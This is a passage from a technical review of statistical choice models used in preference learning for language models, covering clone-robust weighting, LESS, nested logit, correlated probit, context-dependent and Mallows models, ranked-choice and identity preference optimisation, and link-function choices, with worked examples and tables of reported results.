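To calculate the weights, imagine every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of that space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. In one of their examples the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has responses at three corners:

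| Response | Weight before | Weight with a near copy at (0.9, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The near copy takes most of the weight that the response at (1, 1) had. The two together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the fitted scores change by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that each annotator's reward changes gradually across the space and that the win rates in the data match those in the population.

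An experiment tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated the annotators. Each description focused on romance, art or food, and the annotators had the same cycle of preferences as in the example with a, b and c. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are close to those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset and art in the one with restaurants, as the three-response example predicts. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed between datasets.

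Procaccia and colleagues designed this study to show the problem, and they say it doesn't establish how common clones are in practice. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such sharp groups. Their theory also assumes that every pair is compared many times, but in the case study, as in much real data, each response appears only once. They suggest clustering similar responses and treating each cluster as one option.

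The weights depend on how distance between responses is measured, in this case using numerical summaries of the text called embeddings. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings even when an annotator judges them very differently. The weights also favour unusual responses. A garbled answer with no near neighbours can strongly influence the fit because it represents a large region of the embedding space, even though hardly any real answers fall there. The method also doesn't resolve the disagreement among the annotators. In the three-response example, it keeps response a on top when someone copies response c, but response a led originally only because the dataset contained one response of each kind.

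### Building similarity into the choice rule

Bobu and colleagues change the choice model instead of the weights in the dataset. They work on robots that learn what people want from demonstrations of movement. Luce's rule is the usual model there too, with every possible path as an option, and many of those paths are almost identical. Their model, LESS, divides each option's worth by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

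P(i) ∝ w(i) / [s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, n)].

Here w(i) is again the worth of option i, and s(i, j) is the similarity of options i and j. If an option's similarity to itself is 1, the sum is 1 for an option unlike all the others and close to 3 for one of three near copies.

Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal worths, the two cat words have similarity s, and neither resembles "dog". The chance of choosing "dog" is then (1 + s)/(3 + s), which rises from Luce's answer of 1/3 when s is 0 to 0.47 when s is 0.8 and 1/2 when s is 1. In the path study, LESS treated the three right-hand paths as copies and predicted that 47.5% of people would still go left. The observed 41% was not significantly different, although people favoured one of the right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

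The same correction would fix the reward model in Xu and colleagues' example. A1 and A2 each have a crowding of 2, and B has a crowding of 1. To produce choice shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, the worths must be in the ratio 0.6 to 0.6 to 0.4, which matches the 3 to 2 pairwise preference for either A1 or A2 over B.

With only two options, both are equally crowded because similarity is symmetric, so the correction cancels and LESS becomes Bradley-Terry. Pairwise data therefore can't show whether LESS models annotators better than Luce's rule does. LESS also can't fix the problem in the pairwise dataset that contains an extra copy of c, because that problem comes from how often each comparison appears.

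The benefits for learning depend on whether people choose this way. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of two models, LESS and Luce's rule, and tried to recover the underlying goal. Each model did better on its own demonstrations. Luce's rule gave too little influence to demonstrations in crowded parts of the space, because many similar paths made each one look like an unlikely choice, and too much to demonstrations in sparse parts.

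They also asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. One task was to keep it away from a laptop. An arm can take too many paths to list, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, with one demonstration and samples of 10 to 100 paths, the learner's conclusions varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under Luce's rule. With 300 or more paths, there was no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the conclusions were more stable under Luce's rule. Because the true goal was unknown, these tests could measure how consistent the conclusions were but not whether they were accurate.

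A developer who applied LESS to text would have to decide in advance what makes two answers similar and how quickly similarity fades with distance. Bobu and colleagues set this rate automatically from a sample of options. If similarity fades too fast, near copies count as separate options, and if it fades too slowly, all options count as equally similar. Either mistake brings LESS's predictions back toward Luce's rule. The similarity measure also has to reflect the differences that annotators notice. Some nested and correlated models try to learn these differences from annotators' choices, but LESS does not.

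## Which models drop the independence assumption, and what data do they need?

LESS corrects for near copies only if a developer supplies a good measure of similarity. Other models use people's choices to estimate how the options compete. Each replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) with a different assumption. Most have more parameters than Plackett-Luce, and pairwise comparisons often can't determine them.

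### Nested logit

Nested logit is a small step away from Luce's rule. The developer sorts the options into groups, called nests, and the model treats a choice as picking a nest and then an option within it. For a nest N, a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how different its members are. The worth of the nest is

W(N) = ( Σ exp(r(j)/λ) )^λ, summed over the options j in N,

and an option i in that nest has probability

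P(i) = W(N) / [sum of the worths of all nests] × exp(r(i)/λ) / Σ exp(r(j)/λ).

When λ is 1, nested logit reduces to Luce's rule. An option alone in its nest keeps its ordinary worth. *Beyond Pairwise* lists nested logit among the random utility models, with correlated noise from the extreme value family, which includes the Gumbel distribution. The correlation between the noise terms of two options in the same nest is 1 − λ², so a nest of near copies has a λ close to 0.

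If the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores and the two cat words share a nest, that nest has a worth of 2^λ, so "dog" wins with probability 1/(1 + 2^λ). This probability is 1/3 when λ is 1 and about 0.41 when λ is 0.5, and it approaches the plausible answer of 1/2 as λ approaches 0. IIA still holds between "cat" and "feline", but no longer between either of them and "dog".

The model can also correct the case in which a majority loses, if the data determine λ. In that example, people chose A1, A2 and B 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, although 60% of them preferred the A responses. With A1 and A2 in one nest, every value of λ fits these shares exactly, because the worth of each A response relative to B can be 1.5/2^λ. B gets the highest score if λ is above 0.585, and the A responses do if it is below. More choices from the same three responses can't determine λ, but choices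 from a set of a different size can. When people choose between A1 and B alone, A1 wins 60% of the time, so its worth must be 1.5 and λ must be close to 0.

Pairwise comparisons are sometimes enough to estimate λ. The win probability is σ(gap) for two options in different nests, but σ(gap/λ) for two in the same nest. If A1 scores 0.5 above A2 and λ is 0.5, A1 beats A2 73% of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry would predict 62% from their results against B. But if A1 and A2 are equally good, each wins half of their comparisons whatever λ is, so the pairs contain no information about it.

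Nested logit takes little compute, and for a fixed λ its loss is still convex in the scores. It adds only one parameter for each nest with two or more members. Sorting the options into nests is difficult because each answer can belong to only one nest, but an answer may share its topic with one answer and its tone with another. A developer would also need a rule for placing responses that no annotator has seen.

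### Correlated probit

A correlated probit model needs no groups. The options' utilities follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean μ(i) for each option and a covariance for each pair. The covariance is positive if people who like one option more than average also tend to like the other. A person chooses the option with the highest utility. This is Thurstone's model without the requirement of equal and independent noise.

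Under this model, i beats j with probability

Φ( [μ(i) − μ(j)] / s(i, j) ), where s(i, j)² = var(i) + var(j) − 2 cov(i, j)

and Φ is the normal curve. A pairwise win rate therefore reveals the gap between two means only as a multiple of the spread s(i, j). If the win rate is high, the gap may be large, or the two utilities may vary closely together.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that for any such model with three or more options, infinitely many others produce exactly the same pairwise win rates. This is plausible because a model of ten options has 53 free parameters, even after the level and scale of the utilities are set by convention, but there are only 45 pairwise rates.

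The clearest case is the one where all the means are equal. The numerator in the formula is then zero, so every pair splits 50/50 whatever the covariances are. Suppose A1 and A2 are correlated, B is independent of both, and all three have the same mean and variance. A choice among the three reveals what the pairs hide:

| Correlation of A1 and A2 | Any pair | B chosen from all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
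| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

### Why choices among three are enough

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that observations of three options at a time determine all the means and covariances, once the arbitrary level and scale are fixed. Their proof uses the probabilities of the six rankings of three options. As with other random utility models, these probabilities can be calculated from best-of-three choices and pairwise win rates. The pairwise win rates are necessary because, with only three options in total, best-of-three choices alone give two independent probabilities, while the model has four free parameters.

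The argument is geometric. Only differences between utilities matter, so three utilities can be represented as a point in a plane. Three lines through one point, one for each pair of options, divide the plane into six wedges, each corresponding to one ranking. The population is normally distributed over this plane. Stretching the plane until the distribution is circular changes the angles between the lines. Each pairwise win rate then gives the distance from the centre of the distribution to one of the lines. Given these distances, the share of the population inside a wedge gives the angle between two lines. The angles determine the covariances, and the distances determine the means.

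With more than three options, solving each group of three gives results on a separate scale. The spread s(i, j) must be the same in any two groups that share the pair (i, j), so matching it puts both groups on a common scale. Repeating this step puts all the groups on the same scale.

Estimating the means and covariances requires on the order of n²/ε² three-way rankings, ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of options and ε is the largest error allowed in any mean or covariance. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Every pair has to appear in about 1/ε² rankings, each ranking covers only three pairs, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many options require about 100 times as many rankings.

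That rate describes only how the required sample size grows, so it can't be used to estimate an actual sample size. The guarantee also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. γ can't exceed 1/6, and it falls when two options, such as A1 and A2, are near copies, because B then rarely ranks between them. In the table, a correlation of 0.8 lowers γ from 0.17 to 0.07, which multiplies the sample size the guarantee requires by several hundred million. The bound is surely loose, and it is loosest when options are near copies, which is the case that motivates the model.

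For a reward model, each option is a prompt combined with a response, so the number of options n is enormous and most pairs of options never appear in the same comparison. Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt. We therefore can't learn from separate choices by anonymous people whether someone who likes terse answers to one prompt also likes them for another. That requires several choices from the same person.

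### How much correlation helps in practice

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested prediction for individuals. They took six options from a user, revealed how that user ranked four of them, and predicted which of the other two the user preferred. The logit model, as economists call Luce's rule, can't use the first four, because its utilities are independent. The correlated probit can. The table gives the median accuracy on some of their data:

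| Data | Logit | Probit fitted to pairs | Probit fitted to best-of-three choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, equal means, covariances of ±1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, random means, covariances of ±1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic, random means, no correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Complete sushi rankings | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Ratings of jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
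| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The equal-means row illustrates the theorem. Models fitted to pairs predict no better than chance, while choices among three raise accuracy to 0.79. The second row shows that this is an extreme case. When the means differ, infinitely many models still fit the pairwise data, but the one the researchers fitted predicted as well as the model fitted to best-of-three data. Where there was no correlation, the pairwise probit estimated one anyway and did worse than the logit.

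The best-of-three probit improves only slightly on the logit on real data. Its largest improvement, from 0.66 to 0.68, was on the complete sushi rankings, in which every person ranked every item. On the other real datasets it was within about 0.01 of the logit in either direction. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong differences in average popularity, which the logit already captures. The pairwise probit was worse than the logit on every real dataset, by 0.01 to 0.05, so a developer with only pairs would have done better to keep the logit.

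Some of the films had text embeddings instead of separate identities. This setup is closer to that of a reward model, which has to score responses that were not in its training data. On these films, the best-of-three probit and the logit had the same accuracy to two decimal places.

A small gain in accuracy can still change a decision. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to design a sushi menu that maximises the average utility of a person's favourite item on it. For a menu of one, all the models chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the logit chose fatty tuna and tuna. Under Luce's rule, a menu's value depends only on the sum of its items' worths, so the best menu consists of the items with the highest worths, however similar they are. The best-of-three probit paired sea urchin with a tuna sushi. People disagree strongly about sea urchin, and those who like it tend to like tuna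 less, so the second item suits people who don't much like the first. In the test population, more people found their favourite sushi on the probit's menus of two and three than on the logit's.

This example also shows that correlation matters when a system offers several responses at once or predicts one person's taste from earlier choices. The KL-regularised policy maximises average reward, so it depends on the mean rewards and not on their covariances. For that policy, a correlated model helps only if it improves the estimates of the means, as it would for choices from sets that contain near copies.

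### Context-dependent choice

Nested logit and probit models give each option a utility that doesn't depend on the other options, and explain the failure of IIA by correlated noise. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let the other options change the utility itself. In their context-dependent model, the probability of choosing i from a set S is

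P(i | S) ∝ exp( Σ u(i, j) ), summed over the other options j in S.

The number u(i, j) measures how much the presence of j raises or lowers the appeal of i.

The context-dependent model is a truncated version of a more general one. If each option may have a different utility in every set, a softmax can reproduce any choice probabilities, as long as none is zero. That utility can be split into a part for the option itself, a part for each other option present, a part for each pair of other options, and so on. With ten options, the complete expansion has 4,097 free parameters. Luce's rule keeps only the first part and has nine. The context-dependent model keeps the first two parts and has 89, or n(n − 1) − 1 for n options. To save parameters, one can give each option two short vectors of length r and set u(i, j) to the dot product of i's first vector and j's second, which takes 2nr parameters.

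Luce's rule is a special case in which u(i, j) is minus the score of j. Each option's total is then minus the sum of its rivals' scores, which leaves out its own score, so options with higher scores have higher totals.

The model can handle "dog", "cat" and "feline" without any groups. If u is −ln 2 between the two cat words and zero everywhere else, all three pairs split evenly. In the set of three, "dog" has a weight of 1 and each cat word has a weight of 1/2, which gives the correct shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

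Truncation causes an error when a third cat word is added. If it interacts with the others in the same way, each cat word now has two rivals and its weight falls to 1/4. The three together weigh 3/4 against 1 for "dog", so the share of "dog" rises from 50% to 57%, although nobody has gained a reason to prefer dogs. The model assumes that pairwise effects add up, so it counts the same redundancy twice. Nested logit with λ near 0 would keep "dog" at 50%.

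No random utility model could produce that rise, because adding an option never turns a loss for "dog" into a win. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) points out that the context-dependent model lies outside this class. That is an advantage if people respond to context. Seshadri and colleagues mention the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when it lies between two extremes.

Choices from sets of a single size never determine the numbers u(i, j), even in the low-dimensional version. If people choosing among A, B and C pick them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, Luce's rule implies that A beats B by 8 to 1, but the context-dependent model is compatible with any result for any pair. Choices from all the sets of two different sizes are enough, provided that at least one size is neither two nor n. For ten options, all 45 pairs and all 120 sets of three are enough, whereas the unrestricted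 model needs data on all 1,013 sets. Seshadri and colleagues note that even a mixture of two Luce models requires two set sizes.

The model also provides a practical test of IIA, which checks whether the model fits the same choices significantly better than Luce's rule does. Unlike a test against the unrestricted model, this test rarely rejects IIA when it holds. On simulated data that satisfied IIA, it did so slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should at the 5% significance level. It strongly rejected IIA on two popular collections of real choices, SFWork and SFShop.

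### Context-dependent rankings

Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, apply the same choice rule repeatedly, as Plackett-Luce does with Luce's rule, and call the result contextual repeated selection. Each chosen option leaves the set and stops affecting the others.

Rankings suit this model because one ranking of ten options contains a choice from ten, a choice from nine, and so on down to two. A single ranking isn't enough, because it includes only one of the ten possible sets of nine and the known condition requires all of them. Seshadri and colleagues prove that, for n options, on the order of n(log n)² rankings meet the condition with high probability.

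For ℓ rankings of n options, the squared error of Plackett-Luce scales as n/ℓ. The proven rate for the contextual model is weaker, at n⁷/ℓ. Seshadri and colleagues call that rate unsatisfying and attribute it to their analysis, since the error in simulations was closer to n²/ℓ, or nr/ℓ with vectors of length r.

They compared the models on rankings held out from training. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

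| Data | Plackett-Luce | Contextual, vectors of length 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Nascar races | 113.0 | 102.6 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| PREF-SOC, a collection of ranking datasets | 5.52 | 5.54 |

On the sushi data, the contextual model gives a typical unseen ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett-Luce gives it. PREF-SOC was the only dataset that showed no gain. On the election data, the two models predicted first place about equally well, but the contextual model predicted the next few places better. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop, so each choice changes the odds for the candidates who remain.

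The contextual model learns separate numbers for each option, which works when the same options recur across rankings, as sushi items and election candidates do. Language model responses rarely recur, so a developer would need a network that predicts u(i, j) from the text of both responses. A response would no longer have a single score, because its score would depend on the alternatives it is compared with. Before training a policy on the network, someone would have to decide which alternatives to score each response against.

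### Mallows models

A Mallows model has no scores at all. It starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

P(ranking) ∝ φ^d.

d is a ranking's distance from the central ranking, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. A small φ means that most people agree with the central ranking, and a φ close to 1 means all rankings are almost equally likely. The usual distance, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

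Fitting the model is hard because the central ranking can't change gradually. Finding the best central ranking is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Computing the probability of a choice from a subset can also require summing over all the rankings that would lead to that choice.

Tang and Feng use a different distance, the reverse major index, which avoids the sum. It looks only at neighbours in the ranking. If the options in places k and k + 1 are in the wrong order, it adds n − k to the distance, so an error near the top costs more. The table shows both distances for a central ranking of ABC and a φ of 0.5:

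| Ranking | Kendall's tau | Reverse major index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 0.190 | 0.095 |
| BCA | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| CAB | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With the reverse major index, the chance of choosing an option from any set is proportional to φ^m, where m is the number of options in the set that rank above it in the central ranking. Here people choose A, B and C in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The better option in any pair wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 2/3, whether the two are adjacent or at opposite ends of the central ranking. Oddly, BCA, which puts the best response last, is twice as likely as BAC, which puts it second.

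This model violates IIA, since the ratio of A to C is 4 to 1 when B is present and 2 to 1 when it isn't. But dropping IIA helps only if the new assumption matches the way IIA fails, and this model's assumption doesn't fit near copies. It can't give "cat" and "feline" equal shares unless φ is 1, which gives every option the same share. In the example where 60% of people prefer the A responses, the central ranking that best fits the choices among the three responses still puts B first.

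Mallows models did badly in Seshadri and colleagues' comparison. On the sushi data, their negative log-likelihood was 22.23, compared with 14.24 for Plackett-Luce, and overall they fit worse than a model that gives every ranking the same probability. A fast approximate search chose the central ranking, so the search rather than the model may explain part of the failure.

### Ranked choice preference optimisation

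In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng use these models to train language models. Their method, ranked choice preference optimisation, generalises direct preference optimisation (DPO). A developer picks a choice model, writes the probability of the annotator's choice or partial ranking under that model, and replaces each reward with h(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], as in DPO.

They try two choice models. Multinomial logit, another name for Luce's rule, gives the top-choice loss when annotators name a winner. When annotators name the best two in order, it gives the first two factors of the Plackett-Luce loss. Both keep IIA. The other model is Mallows with the reverse major index. When annotators name a winner, minus the log of its probability is, apart from a constant, −log φ times the number of rivals that the policy places above it. That count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has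 no useful slope. Tang and Feng smooth it with the logistic function:

loss = −log φ × Σ σ(h(y) − h(winner)), summed over the other responses y.

Tang and Feng estimate φ for each prompt from the uncertainty in the language model's prediction of each next word, rather than from annotators. Prompts with less uncertain predictions get more weight.

The smoothed Mallows loss responds much less than the DPO loss to labels that strongly contradict the policy's scores. If the policy scores the rejected response 3 above the chosen one, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.95, close to its maximum. The slope of the Mallows loss, leaving out the factor −log φ, is only 0.045, and it is largest when the two scores are equal. The Mallows loss therefore limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also does little to correct the policy's confident mistakes.

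For the experiments, the base models wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst of the five. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
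| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| IPO | 38.0% | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| Multinomial logit, winner only | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, winner only | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

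IPO and SimPO, like DPO, train a policy directly on pairs. Tang and Feng's headline gain of 19.5 percentage points on the raw AlpacaEval measure is over IPO, because they count DPO and SimPO as special cases of their framework. The best Mallows variant beat DPO by 12.8 points on the raw measure but by only 0.7 after the adjustment for length, and SimPO scored higher than that variant on the adjusted measure. Much of the raw gain seems to be associated with longer answers.

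The advantage also depends on the judge. When GPT-5 mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, DPO scored 25.9% and the top-two Mallows variant 25.8%. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and the same judge, Mallows scored 51.0% and DPO 49.4%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

Ranking more of the five responses made little difference. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows variants trained on the top one, two, three and four responses scored between 36.3% and 37.7%. Training on sets of five took about 3.5 hours with each choice model Tang and Feng used, compared with 1.5 hours for DPO on pairs. DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two took 11.5 hours and did worse than ordinary DPO on every measure.

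Haldar and colleagues included the Mallows method in their comparison of ranking losses. On all four base models, it had a win rate 2 to 14 percentage points higher than Plackett-Luce DPO, but lower than both losses they proposed.

The shape of the loss is a likelier cause of these gains than dropping IIA. IIA imposes no constraint when there are only two responses, yet the Mallows loss on pairs already beat DPO by 8.5 points on the raw AlpacaEval measure. The labels also came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so a near copy could never take votes from another response. These experiments did not test whether a Mallows model describes human annotators better than Plackett-Luce.

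### Assumptions and minimum data

The table assumes ten options, each of which recurs often enough to have its own parameters. The last column gives the least informative kind of data that can determine those parameters.

| Model | Assumption in place of IIA | Free numbers | Minimum data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plackett-Luce | None, it keeps IIA | 9 | Pairs |
| Nested logit | IIA within known groups and between the groups | 9, plus one per group of two or more | Pairs if group members differ in score, otherwise two set sizes |
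| Correlated probit | Jointly normal utilities | 53 | Rankings of three, or best-of-three choices with pairs |
| Context-dependent choice | Effects of other options add up | 89, fewer with short vectors | Choices from sets of two sizes |
| Contextual repeated selection | The same, with choices from the top down | 89, fewer with short vectors | Many full rankings |
| Mallows | Only the order in a central ranking matters | One ranking and φ | Pairs |

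## Does it matter which curve turns score gaps into probabilities?

With only two responses on offer, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) imposes no constraint, and the shape of the link function is one of the few assumptions left. Besides the logistic curve, which comes from Gumbel noise, and the normal curve, which comes from Gaussian noise, some researchers use a linear link:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + γ · [r(A) − r(B)], cut off at 0 and 1,

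where γ sets the steepness. The linear link needs a noise difference that is spread evenly between two limits. Two independent noise terms with the same distribution can't produce this, because their difference is always more likely to be close to zero than close to any other value. It could describe a population whose leanings towards one response or the other are spread evenly.

A 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 on the logistic curve, 0.25 standard deviations of the noise difference on the normal curve, and 0.1 on the linear curve when γ is 1. These units are arbitrary, so the table rescales each curve to make the gap for a 60% win rate equal to 1.

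| Win rate | Logistic | Normal | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 17.0 | 12.2 | 4.99 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 5 or more |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree for probabilities up to 90%, but their tails differ beyond that. The logistic curve has the heaviest tail of the three, so upsets become rare only when the score gap is large. The normal curve's tail falls faster, and the linear curve has no tail.

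The tail also determines how strongly a wrong label affects the fit when the score gap is large. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, while that of the normal loss keeps growing with the gap. The linear curve gives any upset beyond its cut-off a probability of zero, so a single mislabeled pair makes the loss infinite there, and the fitted model cannot have a gap that large for that pair.

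### Unanimous labels and identity preference optimisation

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Fitting the logistic curve to these labels pushes the score gaps towards infinity, because no finite gap gives a win rate of 100%. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the gap is β times the change in the policy's log-odds, so an infinite gap drives the probability of the rejected response to zero, whatever the value of β.

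Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues analysed this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). They argued that near-deterministic preferences make DPO overfit the dataset and ignore the KL penalty, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also reports their explanation that DPO removes an important source of regularisation, the separately learned reward function.

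Their remedy starts from a more general objective, which maximises

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − τ × KL divergence from the reference model.

Here y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ, τ has the role of β, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Bradley-Terry holds and Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ turns each win rate back into a score gap, and the objective is the usual one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(P) = P, so a response's reward is its average win rate against responses from μ. Two average win rates can't differ by more than 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/τ). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) draws the same contrast between DPO, whose implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term, and IPO, whose preferences are bounded.

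Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one comparison is

loss = ( log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2τ) )².

If τ is 0.1, the target 1/(2τ) is 5. Training raises the odds of the chosen response by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the loss increases if the policy raises them further.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes IPO as free of any preference model because it doesn't rely on Bradley-Terry. That is true of the derivation, but IPO still converts win rates into gaps. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of (p − 1/2)/τ. With τ at 0.1, win rates of 60%, 90% and 99% give gaps of 1, 4 and 4.9, which are the values in the table's linear column. A rise from 90% to 100% therefore adds as much to the gap as a rise from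 50% to 60%.

The bound is a drawback when the reference model gives the wrong response a much higher probability than the right one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO trains the policy towards a constant margin over the reference model's log-odds. If the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one and τ is 0.1, a policy with zero loss still makes the rejected response about 6.7 times as likely.

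IPO's rewards also depend on the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the optimal policy in terms of the win rates, the reference policy and the distribution μ that supplies the comparisons. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 98.8% of the time. If μ produces all three equally often, A's average win rate is 0.30 above B's, and with τ at 0.1 the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 19. If μ produces C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the factor is only 3.3, even though the preference between A and B is unchanged, because both nearly always beat C.

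*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* reports a synthetic bandit experiment in which DPO overfit and IPO did not. A bandit is a problem with a few fixed actions, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show that it matters for language models. In Tang and Feng's experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IPO scored below DPO on all three measures.

### When only the order counts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs order consistency but not accurate probabilities. Order consistency means that the model puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward does. Its scores can then be any strictly increasing function of the true reward, and a developer who uses them to pick the best response will make the same choice as with the true reward.

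Nobody observes the true reward, so Sun and colleagues measure how often the model's order agrees with the annotators' labels. They assume only that annotators are more often right when the gap in true reward is larger, which holds for both the logistic and normal curves. They prove that a model that agrees with the labels often enough also agrees with the true order most of the time. But the guarantee requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. On new data, no model can be expected to agree with more labels than the annotators get right, so the theorem guarantees nothing when more than 15% of labels are wrong.

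An ordinary classifier has been proposed as a replacement for Bradley-Terry. It looks at one response at a time, predicts whether that response was chosen or rejected in its pair, and uses the log-odds of "chosen" as the score. In effect, it estimates how often a response beats its typical opponents. If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry worths of 3, 2 and 1 and every pair appears equally often, they win 67.5%, 53.3% and 29.2% of their comparisons. The classifier's scores are then 0.73, 0.13 and −0.89. These scores preserve the order, but the gap between A and C is 1.62 instead of the Bradley-Terry gap of ln 3, or 1.10.

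Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets with six models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. They used existing reward models to provide the "true" reward and to simulate annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. They also varied the number of labels, from 5,000 to 40,000, and how they selected pairs. The new reward models were small networks or decision-tree ensembles that took a numerical summary of each response as input. To test a reward model, they generated 500 responses to each new prompt, picked the response it scored highest and looked up that response's true reward.

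The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less as label errors increased. With 40,000 labels or fewer and a fixed, moderate level of noise, the classifiers consistently did better.

This is good evidence that Bradley-Terry isn't necessary for picking the best of many responses. It is weaker evidence that the curve doesn't matter, because the simulated annotators followed the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes. Bradley-Terry did worse despite assuming the right curve, so the classifiers' advantage must come from something else, such as how each method handles noise. The experiment also never used the size of the score gaps, which the classifiers distort.

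Neither method requires the two responses to answer the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. These pairs had larger reward gaps on average, which made the simulated labels more accurate, and the resulting reward models picked better responses. The benefit was greatest when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. However, the simulation does not account for the possibility that people find it harder to compare a recipe with legal advice than to compare two recipes.

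However, larger gaps are harder to estimate accurately. In Sun and colleagues' analysis of Bradley-Terry, a small error in a win rate p produces an error in the score gap about 1/[p(1 − p)] times as large, a factor of 4 at a win rate of 50% and 101 at 99%. They therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, which weakens the case for comparing across prompts.

### Near-certain preferences

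Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what these errors do to predictions about pairs that nobody compared. In their example, A beats C 99% of the time, C beats B 2% of the time, and the model has to predict how often A beats B. Two training runs on the same data end up with slightly different rates for A against C, 98.01% and 99.99%. Applying their method to all three curves gives these predictions for A against B:

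| Curve | If A beats C 98.01% of the time | If A beats C 99.99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 50.1% | 99.5% |
| Normal | 50.1% | 95.2% |
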